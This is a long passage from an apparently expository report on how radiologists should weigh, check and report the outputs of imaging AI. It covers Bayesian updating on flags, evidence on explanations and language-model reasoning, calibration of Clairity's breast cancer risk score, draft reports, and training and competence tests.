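
- **Flag:** the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9. The odds become 9 to 19, a probability of 32%.
- **No flag:** the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 1/9. The odds become 1 to 171, a probability of 0.6%.

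After the flag, a brain haemorrhage is still less likely than not, but a 32% chance is too high to send the patient home. The 5% takes the place of prevalence in the predictive value calculation, and is more useful here because it concerns this patient.

The reader must make the 5% estimate before opening the output. An estimate made afterwards already reflects the flag, so multiplying it by 9 counts the flag twice.

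The calculation also assumes conditional independence. Among patients with the disease, the model must be equally likely to flag those the radiologist finds suspicious and those the radiologist doesn't. The same must hold among patients without the disease. This is rarely true when both have read the same scan, since a small, faint haemorrhage is hard for both to detect. In Stockholm, Aidoc's tool flagged 93% of the haemorrhages that the first radiologist had found and 71% of those the radiologist had missed.

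Suppose that, among scans the radiologist puts at 5%, the model detects only 60% of the disease because the cases in this group are subtle. It also flags 15% of the healthy patients, because the calcification that made the radiologist hesitate also triggers false flags. The ratio for a flag is then 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so a flag raises the probability to 17% instead of 32%. The ratio for no flag is 0.40 ÷ 0.85 = 0.47, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability only to 2.4%, about four times the figure from the simple calculation. If the model and the radiologist always made the same mistakes, the output would add no information.

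The assumption also matters when the radiologist is already confident. By the simple calculation, a radiologist who is 90% sure of a haemorrhage should drop to 50% if the model doesn't flag it. But if the blood is plainly visible, something has most likely gone wrong with the model, so the missing flag is only weak evidence against a haemorrhage.

Hospitals can seldom measure how much a particular radiologist's errors overlap with a model's, so the simple calculation is best treated as an upper limit on how much an output should change the reader's estimate. The change can be closer to that limit when the reader's estimate is based on information the model did not have, such as an earlier scan or the patient's history. For the same reason, a third piece of evidence from outside the images may resolve a disagreement better than looking at them for longer.

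Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment in which 227 radiologists examining chest X-rays gave the model's predictions too little weight. A reader who occasionally calculates how much a flag should change their estimate can at least notice a habit of ignoring flags.

### Whether the explanation helps

Most imaging models are black boxes (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*). Manufacturers therefore often add an aid for the reader to inspect: a box around the finding, a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result, a confidence score or a set of similar past cases. Newer systems can also write out their reasoning. A good aid would help the reader accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, but most of the evidence supports only the first benefit.

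In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with image-based explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

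In 2024, Prinster and colleagues tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, on chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, and others saw similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with the marked area and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, so neither kind of explanation did much to help them catch the error.

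The similar cases a model retrieves may not reveal its error. If it has mistaken a harmless shadow for a tumour, it may well retrieve tumours that resemble the shadow. The radiologist would also need to see harmless findings that look like tumours.

**Boxes** are useful mainly because they make the third step possible. They also change how people view an image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a small study of chest X-rays, readers found the lesion sooner when a box was on the screen throughout, but they looked at the lesion for longer and took more time over the whole reading. Specialists may benefit less than others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which annotations clearly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians but helped radiologists only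 slightly.

**Heat maps** are harder to interpret. Kitamura and colleagues call them "pseudo-explanations" because software derives them for a model that can't give the evidence for its own prediction. A heat map centred on a shunt or the edge of the image is a good reason to suspect the output, but one centred on the right area is weak support, since the model can still misjudge what is there. Heat maps helped the six radiologists in Pesapane's study keep their correct answers, but the older experiments are less encouraging.

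**Confidence scores** carry more information than a flag, but readers may respond to the flag instead. The model in the veterinary study showed a red triangle whenever its confidence reached 60%. Participants who saw the output from the start identified 20% of the findings just below that threshold (55% to 59%) and 48% of those just above it (60% to 65%). Among participants who read the images before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. The model's confidence was nearly the same just above and just below the threshold, so much of the jump was probably a response to the triangle. A radiologist should therefore check the score, if there is one, before relying fully on a flag.

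The score also isn't necessarily a probability. A score of 70 may not mean that 70 of 100 such patients have the disease, as Fogliato and colleagues warned their participants. High confidence doesn't rule out a serious error either. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study of a strategy that relies on the model's answer when its uncertainty is low. The strategy worked well overall, but would have missed a cancer in a 52-year-old woman whom radiologists had recalled.

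**Written reasoning** is the newest aid. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases alone or with advice from GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. A bare answer or a list of five possible diagnoses brought no clear benefit.

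The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on wrong advice give that conclusion little support:

| What the radiologist saw | How often they gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A bare answer | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| A list of five diagnoses (first one wrong) | 63% to 80% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. The model made different errors in each format, so these percentages come from different cases. Even so, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for bare answers). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but that may have come from radiologists accepting correct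 answers more readily.

In a study by Song and colleagues, which AuntMinnie covered in August 2026, readers rejected correct suggestions less often and accepted wrong ones more often when the model's written rationale was better. In one case, the model misidentified a benign-looking tumour of the lung's lining as a rare cancer and gave a well-argued rationale, and four of five readers agreed with it. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

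A radiologist can still use such a rationale as a list of claims to check against the image. If it mentions a ring-shaped shadow in the right lung, the image should show one. A false claim is a strong reason to distrust the conclusion, but even if every claim is true, the findings may fit several diagnoses.

### Recording a disagreement and reporting a fault

When the radiologist and the model disagree, a useful record contains the radiologist's first answer, the model's output and score, the software version, the final answer and the reason for it. The software can log much of this automatically. The radiologist has to supply the reason, but one line is enough, such as "flag corresponds to calcification, unchanged since 2023".

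Whether the disagreement also belongs in the patient's report is less settled. The American College of Radiology asks practices to consider whether radiologists should report the output and any agreement or disagreement with it, and notes that some states may require them to report the output. A short explanation is most helpful when other people have already seen the flag. If a stroke team has received an alert on their phones, the radiologist who overrides it should call them as well. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, treat the storage of AI results as a separate medicolegal question. Liability for an override depends on more than the contents of the record.

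The log should show whether the radiologist opened the output. In the lung-clot study, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often radiologists hovered over the model's alerts. Radiologists who hovered over 8% of alerts and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with the model's positive flags 81% of the time. The first group may have been ignoring the alerts and the second examining them closely, so the same agreement rate could call for different responses.

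Every model makes some errors, so a single wrong output does not necessarily indicate a fault. Radiologists should report an output immediately if it belongs to another patient or examination, marks the wrong side of the body, or contradicts an obvious finding that the model should detect. They should also report a sudden run of similar errors, even if each seems minor.

A clinician should first report a problem to the practice's clinical champion for the model (the colleague who sponsored its introduction) or to the imaging IT staff. They should then pass it to the governance group, which can compare it with other users' reports and suspend the model if necessary. The College recommends keeping contact details for the champion and the manufacturer's support team with each model's records. It also wants practices' regular peer review to include complications that may involve AI.

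The manufacturer needs the version, the time and the examination's details to reproduce the error. US law requires hospitals to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about a death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and to tell the manufacturer about a serious injury within the same period. A haemorrhage that went untreated because software had left it low on the worklist could qualify. Hospitals and clinicians can report lesser malfunctions to the FDA voluntarily. A report that includes the images, the output and the radiologist's first answer is much easier to investigate than a general complaint that the model is often wrong.

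## Outputs that no reader can check by eye

A clinician can't check a model's estimate of a healthy woman's chance of developing breast cancer within five years by looking at the mammogram again, as a radiologist could check a haemorrhage flag against the scan, because no clinician can read that number from the image. The College's definition requires independent interpretation so that users have their own answer to compare with the output, but even an excellent reader has no such answer for a risk score.

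### Risk scores from mammograms

On 30 May 2025, the FDA authorised the first software to predict breast cancer from a screening mammogram alone (DEN240047). Its maker, Clairity, called it Allix5 in the application and sells it as Clairity Breast. The software analyses the four standard views and returns the woman's percentage chance of developing breast cancer, or being diagnosed with it, within five years. *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk*, a 2025 news release in Applied Radiology, says the software uses subtle patterns that people may not be able to see.

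The FDA created a new device type for this software and requires three warnings in the labelling:

- the output is not meant to guide the interpretation of images;
- users should consider other clinical information when managing the patient;
- the device is not meant to diagnose or detect disease, or to inform its treatment.

The radiologist should finish reading the mammogram before anyone considers Clairity's risk score. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* contrasts this with detection and diagnosis software, which radiologists use while interpreting the images. Whoever plans the woman's future screening compares the score with a threshold in a guideline. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives five-year risks of 1.7% and 3.0% as examples of thresholds above which guidelines typically recommend extra screening or preventive measures.

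A falsely high score could lead to unnecessary scans or preventive drugs, and a falsely low one could deprive a woman of scans or drugs she needs. The FDA also worried that patients might take a low risk to mean no risk and skip ordinary screening. Its safeguards are performance testing, software checks, labelling and monitoring after sale, none of which depends on a clinician noticing that a particular score is wrong.

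In November 2026, the FDA cleared a second product, DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, which also works on 3D mammograms. It predicts breast cancer risk over three, four and five years. Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, reports that more than 90% of US mammography facilities have 3D imaging, which means many more women could now receive a score. A new billing code will help track the use of such software from January 2027. *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) says the data may inform later payment decisions. Neither article gives figures on how well the predicted risks match patients' outcomes, so a practice would need to get those figures from the clearance summary or the manufacturer.

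### What makes a risk score right

A risk score is calibrated if the predicted share of patients develops the disease. Of 1,000 women given a 3% risk, about 30 should develop breast cancer within five years. If 60 do, the score is half what it should be.

A doctor can learn almost nothing about the accuracy of one woman's risk score from her outcome. A score of 3% means that about 30 of every 1,000 women with that score are expected to develop cancer and 970 are not, so either outcome is consistent with it. Suppose the doctor suspects that her real risk was 6%. A healthy outcome is 97% likely if the risk was 3% and 94% likely if it was 6%, so it barely helps the doctor choose between the two figures. Cancer is twice as likely if the risk was 6%, but a single case is still weak evidence for the higher figure.

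A group of 100 women would also be too small to check the score. If their true risk were 3%, there would usually be between zero and six cancers among them, and a risk of 6% would also produce six on average. Among 1,000 women with a 3% risk, the usual range is about 20 to 41, so 60 cancers would be clear evidence of a fault. A radiologist who reads 480 screening mammograms a year, the American minimum, might see 48 women a year whose scores fall in one tenth of the range. Collecting 1,000 of them would take about 21 years, and learning the outcomes for the last ones would take another five.

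Two well-calibrated models can also give the same woman different risks. Suppose one model gives all 1,000 women a risk of 3%, while another gives half of them 1% and half 5%. If five women in the 1% group and 25 in the 5% group develop cancer, both models are perfectly calibrated. A woman in the 5% group gets 3% from the first model and 5% from the second, and each figure matches the cancer rate in the group where that model placed her. The second model is more useful because it separates women at higher and lower risk, an ability called discrimination. The AUC measures only discrimination, so a user needs a separate figure for calibration.

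Some scores aren't probabilities. RevealAI-Lung compares a lung nodule with a database of earlier nodules and returns a similarity score, which its indications describe as "a relative risk score, not a percentage cancer risk", according to Innolitics. TumorSight Risk, cleared in October 2026, estimates five- and ten-year survival without recurrence from breast MRI, pathology and clinical data. But the headline result in OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) is a hazard ratio of 2.81 for the high-risk category, meaning that cancer returned at 2.81 times the rate in the comparison group. If that ratio holds throughout, it fits ten-year risks of 2% and 5.5% as well as 20% and 47%, and a patient deciding on treatment would want to know which pair applies.

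### How well Clairity's score matched what happened

Clairity tested its model on 77,511 examinations from 44,112 women at five US sites. It sorted the examinations into ten equal groups by score and compared the average prediction in each group with the estimated share of women who developed cancer. It then repeated the comparison without "current cancers", meaning those diagnosed within 90 days of a mammogram that the radiologist had called positive.

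| Group by score | Predicted, all | Observed, all | Predicted, no current cancer | Observed, no current cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| Seventh tenth | 2.91% | 3.20% | 2.89% | 2.74% |
| Ninth tenth | 4.48% | 4.94% | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| Highest tenth | 9.05% | 9.19% | 8.65% | 5.73% |

Predicted risks are well calibrated up to about 5%. In the highest tenth of scores, they match outcomes only because the group includes women who already had a cancer that the radiologist had spotted. For the remaining women, whose future screening the score is supposed to inform, the prediction was about 50% too high. The FDA thought this might matter little in practice, since a woman whose true risk is 5.7% is above the guideline thresholds anyway, but it still required a caution on scores above 5%. However, a woman told her risk is 9% might choose a preventive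 drug she would have declined at 6%.

The highest scores partly reflect cancers that are already present, so a radiologist who has just called a mammogram normal and then sees a score of 12% might reasonably want to look again. But the labelling says the score should not guide interpretation, and Clairity did no reader study of whether a second look would help or just cause false alarms.

Discrimination is modest, with an AUC of 0.70 for all women and 0.66 when the current cancers are excluded. Based on the rates in the ten groups, about 47% of the later cancers occurred in the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. Judging by the group averages, roughly a third of the examinations scored above the 3.0% threshold and nearly two thirds above the 1.7% threshold, so a practice that acted on every score above either threshold could face far more demand for breast MRI than it can meet.

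The subgroup results matter most to a clinician with a particular patient. In the full study population, Clairity did not demonstrate acceptable calibration for Asian women, women under 50, women aged 65 or over, or women with implants. When current cancers were excluded, it did so for only one racial or ethnic group, White women, and for no age group. The FDA notes that some of these failures may be due to small samples, the number of tests, or a real weakness in the device. The failures therefore don't prove that the scores are wrong for these women, but a doctor who tells a 45-year-old Black woman that her risk is 3.2% has much weaker evidence for that figure than its precision suggests.

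Scores also vary with how the technologist takes the picture. Clairity simulated repeat mammograms of the same women by altering the images in realistic ways, and a woman's scores varied by an average of 17.5% of their mean. For a score of 3%, that is about half a percentage point in either direction, enough to move her across a threshold. Imaging Technology News' *Researchers* (2026) reports that image-based risk scores change over time and do so differently in women who develop cancer, but a rise from 2.7% to 3.2% between two visits could easily be due to positioning.

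A clinician can still check the input. Clairity's model accepts only directly acquired 2D images from two Hologic systems, so a score based on 2D images reconstructed from a 3D scan is invalid. The clinician can also see whether the woman has implants or a known cancer. These checks can justify discarding a score, but they can't show that it is right.

### Measurements and the outlines behind them

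A measurement is easier to check than a risk, because the quantity already exists in the patient's body. Software typically calculates an organ's volume by outlining the organ on each slice, multiplying each area by the slice thickness and adding up the results. A radiologist who sees that a liver's outline includes part of the stomach knows that the volume is too high without measuring anything.

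Small errors are much harder to see, and they matter more for small structures. If the outline of a round nodule 10 mm across is half a millimetre too wide all the way round, it will look fine on the screen, but the calculated volume will be 33% too high. The same error on a sphere 14 cm across, about the volume of a liver, adds only 2%. A radiologist can therefore accept a liver volume after a quick look at the outlines, but should be more cautious about a nodule whose volume has apparently grown by a quarter.

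Computed coronary flow depends on a simulation that the images don't show. The software outlines the coronary arteries on a contrast CT scan, builds a three-dimensional model of them and simulates blood flow through it. It reports the estimated pressure beyond a narrowing as a fraction of the pressure before it, and a value of 0.80 or less usually suggests that the narrowing restricts flow. A cardiologist can check whether the outline follows the artery and whether movement or a dense calcification has distorted it, but can't see the simulation's assumptions about how easily blood passes through the tiny vessels downstream.

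Small outlining errors matter here as well. In a simple tube, resistance to flow depends on the fourth power of the radius, so drawing a narrowed segment 10% too thin raises its calculated resistance by 52%. In an artery 2 mm wide, a 10% error is 0.2 mm, which is less than the width of a typical CT pixel. But a cardiologist who doubts the result can thread a pressure wire into the artery and measure the pressures directly, whereas no test can directly measure a five-year cancer risk.

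Sometimes the reader can check a finding but not a risk estimate based on it. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for two mammography AI tools* describes software that identifies calcium in the arteries of the breast, with more than 90% sensitivity and more than 88% specificity. A radiologist can see the calcium on the mammogram and reject a false mark. If a product also estimated the woman's risk of a heart attack from the calcium, that estimate would need the same evidence of calibration as Clairity's score.

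### Draft reports

A draft report is in one sense the easiest output to check, because the radiologist can compare its claims with the images. If the draft describes fluid around the left lung, the radiologist can look there. But if it omits a small nodule, the draft has no sentence to check, and the radiologist will find the nodule only by searching the whole image independently of the draft.

Limited forms of report drafting are already on the market. MammoScreen 5, which the FDA cleared on 26 June 2026, can fill an initial mammography report with chosen findings, including the type and position of each lesion. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June, puts findings from other AI models selected by the practice into each radiologist's own template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). Such a draft can be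 no more complete than the models behind it. Templates often contain default sentences such as "No fracture". If none of the practice's models is designed to detect fractures, that sentence could still appear in the draft and look just like a result.

Tools that draft a report directly from the images are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). First Read covers more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Harrison.ai announced a designation for its own drafting software in November.

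A breakthrough designation gives a manufacturer priority review and faster access to FDA advice. It does not allow the manufacturer to sell the device. Neither company had announced a clearance by the start of December 2026, and Harrison.ai's software is for investigational use only. By Harrison.ai's count, only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation.

The companies have reported early results on reporting speed and missed abnormalities. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's announcement, cites a pilot study in which showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate validation covering 14 important findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. In an interview for *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance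 and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of a company in this field, put the efficiency gain from drafts at 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports.

None of these figures measures how often radiologists corrected wrong drafts, which determines whether the time saved is safe. Suppose radiologists working alone would miss ten of 100 abnormalities, and the draft contains six of those ten. If they accept all six, they gain six findings. But the draft will also omit some of the 90 they would have found alone. If it omits nine and the radiologists overlook a third of those because of the draft, they lose three findings and still have a net gain of three. If it omits 21, they lose seven at the same rate, which is one more than they gained, and patients are slightly worse off than with no draft.

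Overlooking a third is plausible, since readers in Taib's mammography experiment lost nearly half their sensitivity for cancers the software had missed. With the pre-filled reports in Khoobi's study, readers averaged 25 seconds per X-ray. If such a report contains ten statements, most of them that something is normal, the reader has two and a half seconds to check each one and no time left to look for anything the report omits.

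A study of error detection would have to plant four kinds of mistake in the drafts (an invented finding, the wrong side, a wrong comparison with an earlier scan, and an omission) and count each kind separately. The same radiologists would also have to read the cases without a draft as a control. Comparisons with earlier scans deserve particular attention because Harrison.ai's software also uses earlier images, previous reports and the patient's history. A radiologist has to open the March scan to check "unchanged since March". If the March report was wrong, the draft could repeat its mistake in fluent new wording.

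For routine use, Kottler proposes that a language model compare final reports with the AI's output, much as Assess-AI does, and that radiologists then review a sample of both agreements and disagreements. Reviewing agreements is essential when the AI drafted the report, because if a radiologist signs the draft without noticing an omission, the final report will match the AI's output perfectly.

Radiologists can also read the images first when AI drafts the report, by recording their main findings before they open the draft. This would use up some of the time the draft is supposed to save.

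### What the definition could require instead

The simplest answer is to forbid outputs that users can't verify. The broader version of the American College of Radiology's 2024 draft law came close to this by requiring users to be able to perform the same procedure unaided. Read strictly, that requirement would bar everyone from using Clairity's score. A looser reading would allow doctors to use it if they can estimate breast cancer risk from a questionnaire, because they would be performing the same prognostic procedure by other means.

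The version limited to imaging has the opposite problem, because it may not cover a breast cancer risk score at all. It covers devices whose outputs "enhance and support the interpretation of medical imaging data", and the FDA says that such a score should not guide interpretation. The College probably intended neither result, and seems to have written the definition with marks and flags in mind.

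Under a ban, doctors would still rely on risk estimates that they couldn't check on one patient. They already use formulas such as the Gail and Tyrer-Cuzick models, which calculate risk from details such as family history, but a single woman's outcome can't show whether her Gail score was right. A doctor can at least correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire and repeat the arithmetic, which isn't possible with a model that analyses images. The FDA based its minimum AUC of 0.64 for Clairity on such formulas, so the software's 0.66 in women without current cancer suggests that a ban would reduce accuracy only modestly.

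Another answer is to treat these outputs like laboratory tests. A doctor who orders a blood test can't see whether the result is right, so they rely on the test's validation and the laboratory's quality control. Clinical practice is already moving this way. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that clinicians at a Boston hospital can order Clairity's score and patients can request one at a screening appointment. According to the FDA, ArteraAI Breast, which estimates the risk that a breast cancer will spread, produces a patient report with a score, a high or low category and the risk observed in the validation dataset. Showing the observed risk beside the score is good practice because the doctor can see what happened to earlier patients.

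The comparison with laboratory tests holds only if someone does the quality control. A laboratory regularly runs samples with known values. A hospital could likewise rerun a fixed set of old mammograms after every update to the risk software, and compare the share of women scoring above 3% before and after any change to its mammography machines. Both checks would reveal a sudden shift in the scores, but neither would show whether the scores are calibrated, which takes five years of follow-up and many thousands of women. By then the manufacturer may well have replaced the model. Treatment also complicates the result, since a woman who takes a preventive drug because of a high score may avoid the cancer that the model predicted.

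For this reason the FDA places most of the burden on the manufacturer. Makers of breast cancer risk software must monitor its performance in real use, look for the causes of any change and tell users how well it currently performs. A practice that can't get those figures from its supplier should not report risk scores to patients.

The remaining answer is to change what counts as competence. According to Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, the FDA requires the device's labelling to describe the intended users and any training they need, and to state that only those types of users should interpret the results. A clinician using a breast cancer risk score would need to know which women the manufacturer tested it on, recognise an unsuitable input, understand calibration and explain to a patient that a low risk is not zero. A radiologist has no special advantage over a family doctor or a breast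 surgeon in most of these skills.

The laboratory approach and a changed standard of competence work best together, and only for outputs with no visible counterpart. Draft reports should stay under the original definition because their claims concern things a radiologist can see. Relaxing the requirement because checking is tedious would remove the only protection against omissions. Measurements need both kinds of competence, because the user should be able to judge the outline and know how far to trust the resulting number.

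Users of a risk score would still need independent judgement to decide what to do with it. A normal mammogram is no reason to dismiss a high score, because the score is meant largely for women whose mammograms look normal. Information that the model did not receive is a much better reason to depart from the score. For example, if a woman with a score of 1.2% carries a harmful BRCA1 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, her doctor should plan her screening around the mutation.

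## Training users and testing that they are competent

Radiologists need two kinds of training before they can judge a model's output. General training covers how imaging AI works and why it fails. Product training covers one model: which scans it accepts, which findings it is designed to detect and which mistakes it tends to make. Both are necessary because a radiologist with a certificate in AI may know nothing about the haemorrhage tool their hospital has just installed, and a colleague who has used that tool for a year may never have learned why a scanner upgrade could make it less accurate.

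Hospitals can arrange both kinds of training fairly easily. Few programmes try to test whether a trained radiologist then rejects the wrong outputs and keeps the right ones, which is harder to do.

### General courses on AI

The 2025 syllabus by Kitamura and colleagues is the joint work of the ACR, the RSNA, SIIM and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. It has separate lists of competencies for people who use AI, people who buy it, physicians who help to develop it, and developers. The list for users has five headings, which an appendix sets out in more detail:

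- properties of AI algorithms;
- using AI algorithms effectively;
- limitations of AI;
- safe uses of AI;
- the importance of user feedback.

Much of the reasoning behind the list concerns biased training data and unfamiliar inputs. Kitamura and colleagues also warn of "distinctly non-human failure modes". A radiologist can't anticipate these by asking which scans a colleague would find difficult, so there is good reason to teach them separately.

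The main text discusses sensitivity and specificity under purchasers, and performance metrics again under physicians who work with developers, but not under users. Users need these metrics to work out how often a flag is likely to be right, so a course for users should include some of the purchasers' material.

The societies call their document a syllabus rather than a curriculum because it lists what people should know and leaves the teaching method to others. A residency programme still has to turn an item such as "limitations of AI" into a lesson and decide what counts as having learned it.

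The British curriculum for clinical radiology has included AI since 2021. According to Agarwal and colleagues, trainees must be able to critically appraise new technologies, including machine learning. This covers how developers curate data, privacy and anonymisation, how training data limit a model, and the basics of radiomics, the extraction of numerical features from images. These topics are closer to what a researcher needs than the American list for users, which includes product labelling and the reporting of faults, and a British trainee could master them without ever having to reject a model's output.

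Agarwal and colleagues report that no British postgraduate medical examination or appraisal assesses these skills. Many supervisors are still learning about AI themselves and may not feel able to judge a trainee. The Royal College of Radiologists offers a blended-learning course on AI, but it is optional and trainees pay for it.

The European Society of Radiology wants AI teaching at every stage from medical school to continuing education. In surveys reported in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, only 10.3% of 136 imaging professionals from 25 countries had received formal training in AI, and 88% of 242 in Switzerland said that no specific training was available to them. People who answer a survey about AI may not be typical of their profession, but both surveys suggest that the society's goal is far off.

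In September 2026, the RSNA began offering a certificate program that any radiologist can take online. Imaging Technology News' *AI Certificate Program Being Offered by RSNA* (2026) describes six self-paced modules of case-based and hands-on work on evaluating, implementing and using imaging AI. The announcement mentions no examination. An employer can reasonably treat the certificate as evidence that a radiologist has studied the subject, but not that they can spot a wrong output from the model they use.

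### Training on one product

The American College of Radiology's practice parameter covers the second kind of training. This account of the parameter has so far relied on an earlier draft, which left much for the practice to decide. The wording became stricter during 2026, in the text that went to the College's Council as a resolution.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Text put to the Council |
|---|---|---|
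| Training before use | Documented, and suited to the complexity of the clinical use | The same, with instruction on which patients the model suits, including their ages |
| Instructions for use | Easy for users to reach when the model enters use | The same |
| Training logs | Kept with the model's records | The same |
| Follow-up training | Encouraged after the model has been in use for some time | Required after every new version or change of intended use |
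| Overrides | Practices may monitor how often users override or modify results | Practices should log acceptances, rejections and overrides in a standard form |
| Software failure | Not covered | Users should design, or train in, a way of working without the model |

The Council probably approved the stricter text. When the American College of Radiology announced the approval, it said that practices should define "stop rules" for taking a model out of use, and those rules appear in the resolution but not in the earlier draft. The word "required" in the resolution still expresses only a recommendation.

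Follow-up training could take a lot of time. If a hospital runs a dozen models and each has two new versions a year, a radiologist who uses all of them would need 24 training updates, which at 15 minutes each comes to six hours a year. The American College of Radiology suggests that this training include just-in-time help, common pitfalls and lessons from monitoring. For a small change, a short note that appears with the first output from the new version might be enough. Radiologists should get a full training session when a change is larger, such as when a haemorrhage tool starts to cover a type of bleed it used to exclude.

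Local acceptance testing can supply teaching cases, because it shows the model's mistakes on the hospital's own patients. For instance, a trainer at the Danish hospital that tested RAPID ICH could have used a half-hour session to show users the eight haemorrhages the software missed and a dozen of its false alarms.

A training log usually records only which radiologist attended a session, the date, and the software version covered. A hospital can use it to find users who have missed training on an update.

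### Whether training improves decisions

Two reviews from 2026 found that researchers seldom test competence objectively. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* (Morales-Cevallos, Ma Lam and colleagues, 2026) covered 29 studies published between 2020 and 2025. About 86% reported positive or improved outcomes, but only eight were mainly about performance, the category that included measured gains in reading images or writing reports. The rest concentrated on developing skills such as AI literacy or on learners' engagement, which covered attitudes, confidence and interest. Evidence on whether AI literacy affects long-term clinical performance was limited.

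The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reached a similar conclusion about AI curricula for residents. Most of the outcomes it lists are self-rated confidence or satisfaction. In one of the better-planned programmes, van Kooten and colleagues gave residents three days of lectures, laboratory sessions and discussion. Afterwards the residents rated their confidence in their AI knowledge significantly higher, and 75% said the content applied to their work. These are reasonable results to want from a course, but they don't show that the residents made better decisions, and a resident who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be harder to correct.

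Controlled studies that do measure diagnostic decisions mostly test instead whether AI can teach people to read images. In a multicentre randomised trial, residents learned to diagnose thyroid nodules on ultrasound through conventional, specialty or AI-assisted training. Over 18 months, residents in both the AI-assisted and specialty groups became more accurate than those with conventional training. In another study, trainees in paediatric radiology used an AI system that recommends relevant knowledge. They reported each case 162 seconds faster, and their graded accuracy scores improved by 14% (95% confidence interval 8.1% to 19.8%).

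These results are encouraging for teachers, and a resident who reads thyroid ultrasound better is better equipped to check a model. But neither study tested whether the trainees could tell when a model was wrong. A trainee can learn a lot from software that is usually right and still follow it when it is wrong.

In the chest X-ray experiment by Yu and colleagues, the model's largest errors misled radiologists even though all of them had received brief product training. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without training. Still, it suggests that a short introduction and some examples are not enough to protect users from such errors.

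A trial could test whether the training works by randomly assigning radiologists to receive it or not, then showing both groups the same scans and AI outputs, including some wrong outputs. The researchers would have to count the right outputs each group rejected as well as the wrong ones, because a course that made people afraid of AI could lead them to catch more errors just by rejecting more of everything. Repeating the test six months later with different scans would also help, since users may remember the teaching examples without having learned to judge new ones.

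### What a competence test should measure

Suppose two radiologists each judge the same 100 yes-or-no answers from a model, and 20 of the answers are wrong. Each radiologist overrides 24.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 24 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Right outputs overridden | 8 of 80 | 19 of 80 |
| Final answers that are wrong | 12 | 34 |

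Reader B can't tell good outputs from bad ones, since someone who overrode 24 outputs at random would also catch about five of the wrong ones. Accepting every output would have left 20 errors. Reader A left fewer, but Reader B's overrides made patients worse off than if nobody had checked the model. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference and think the two readers equally vigilant.

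A test therefore needs at least two scores: the share of wrong outputs that a reader rejects and the share of correct outputs that they keep. Reader A scores 80% and 90%, and Reader B scores 25% and 76%. Either score alone is easy to inflate, because a radiologist could catch all 20 errors by rejecting every output, or keep all 80 correct outputs by accepting every one.

The first score should also separate false flags from missed findings. If ten of the 20 errors were false flags and ten were missed haemorrhages, Reader A's 16 could consist of all ten false flags and only six of the haemorrhages. This pattern is likely, because experienced readers seem to be much better at rejecting false flags than at catching findings the model missed.

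The radiologists should also read the same scans without the model, some weeks before or after. If Reader B misses most of those haemorrhages without the model, the problem is image reading, and more training on the product will do little to fix it. If Reader B finds them without the model but misses them with it, the model is influencing the search, and changing the order of reading would make more sense. The test should also record what the radiologist would do next for the patient, because a wrong output can change management even when the reader's diagnosis is right.

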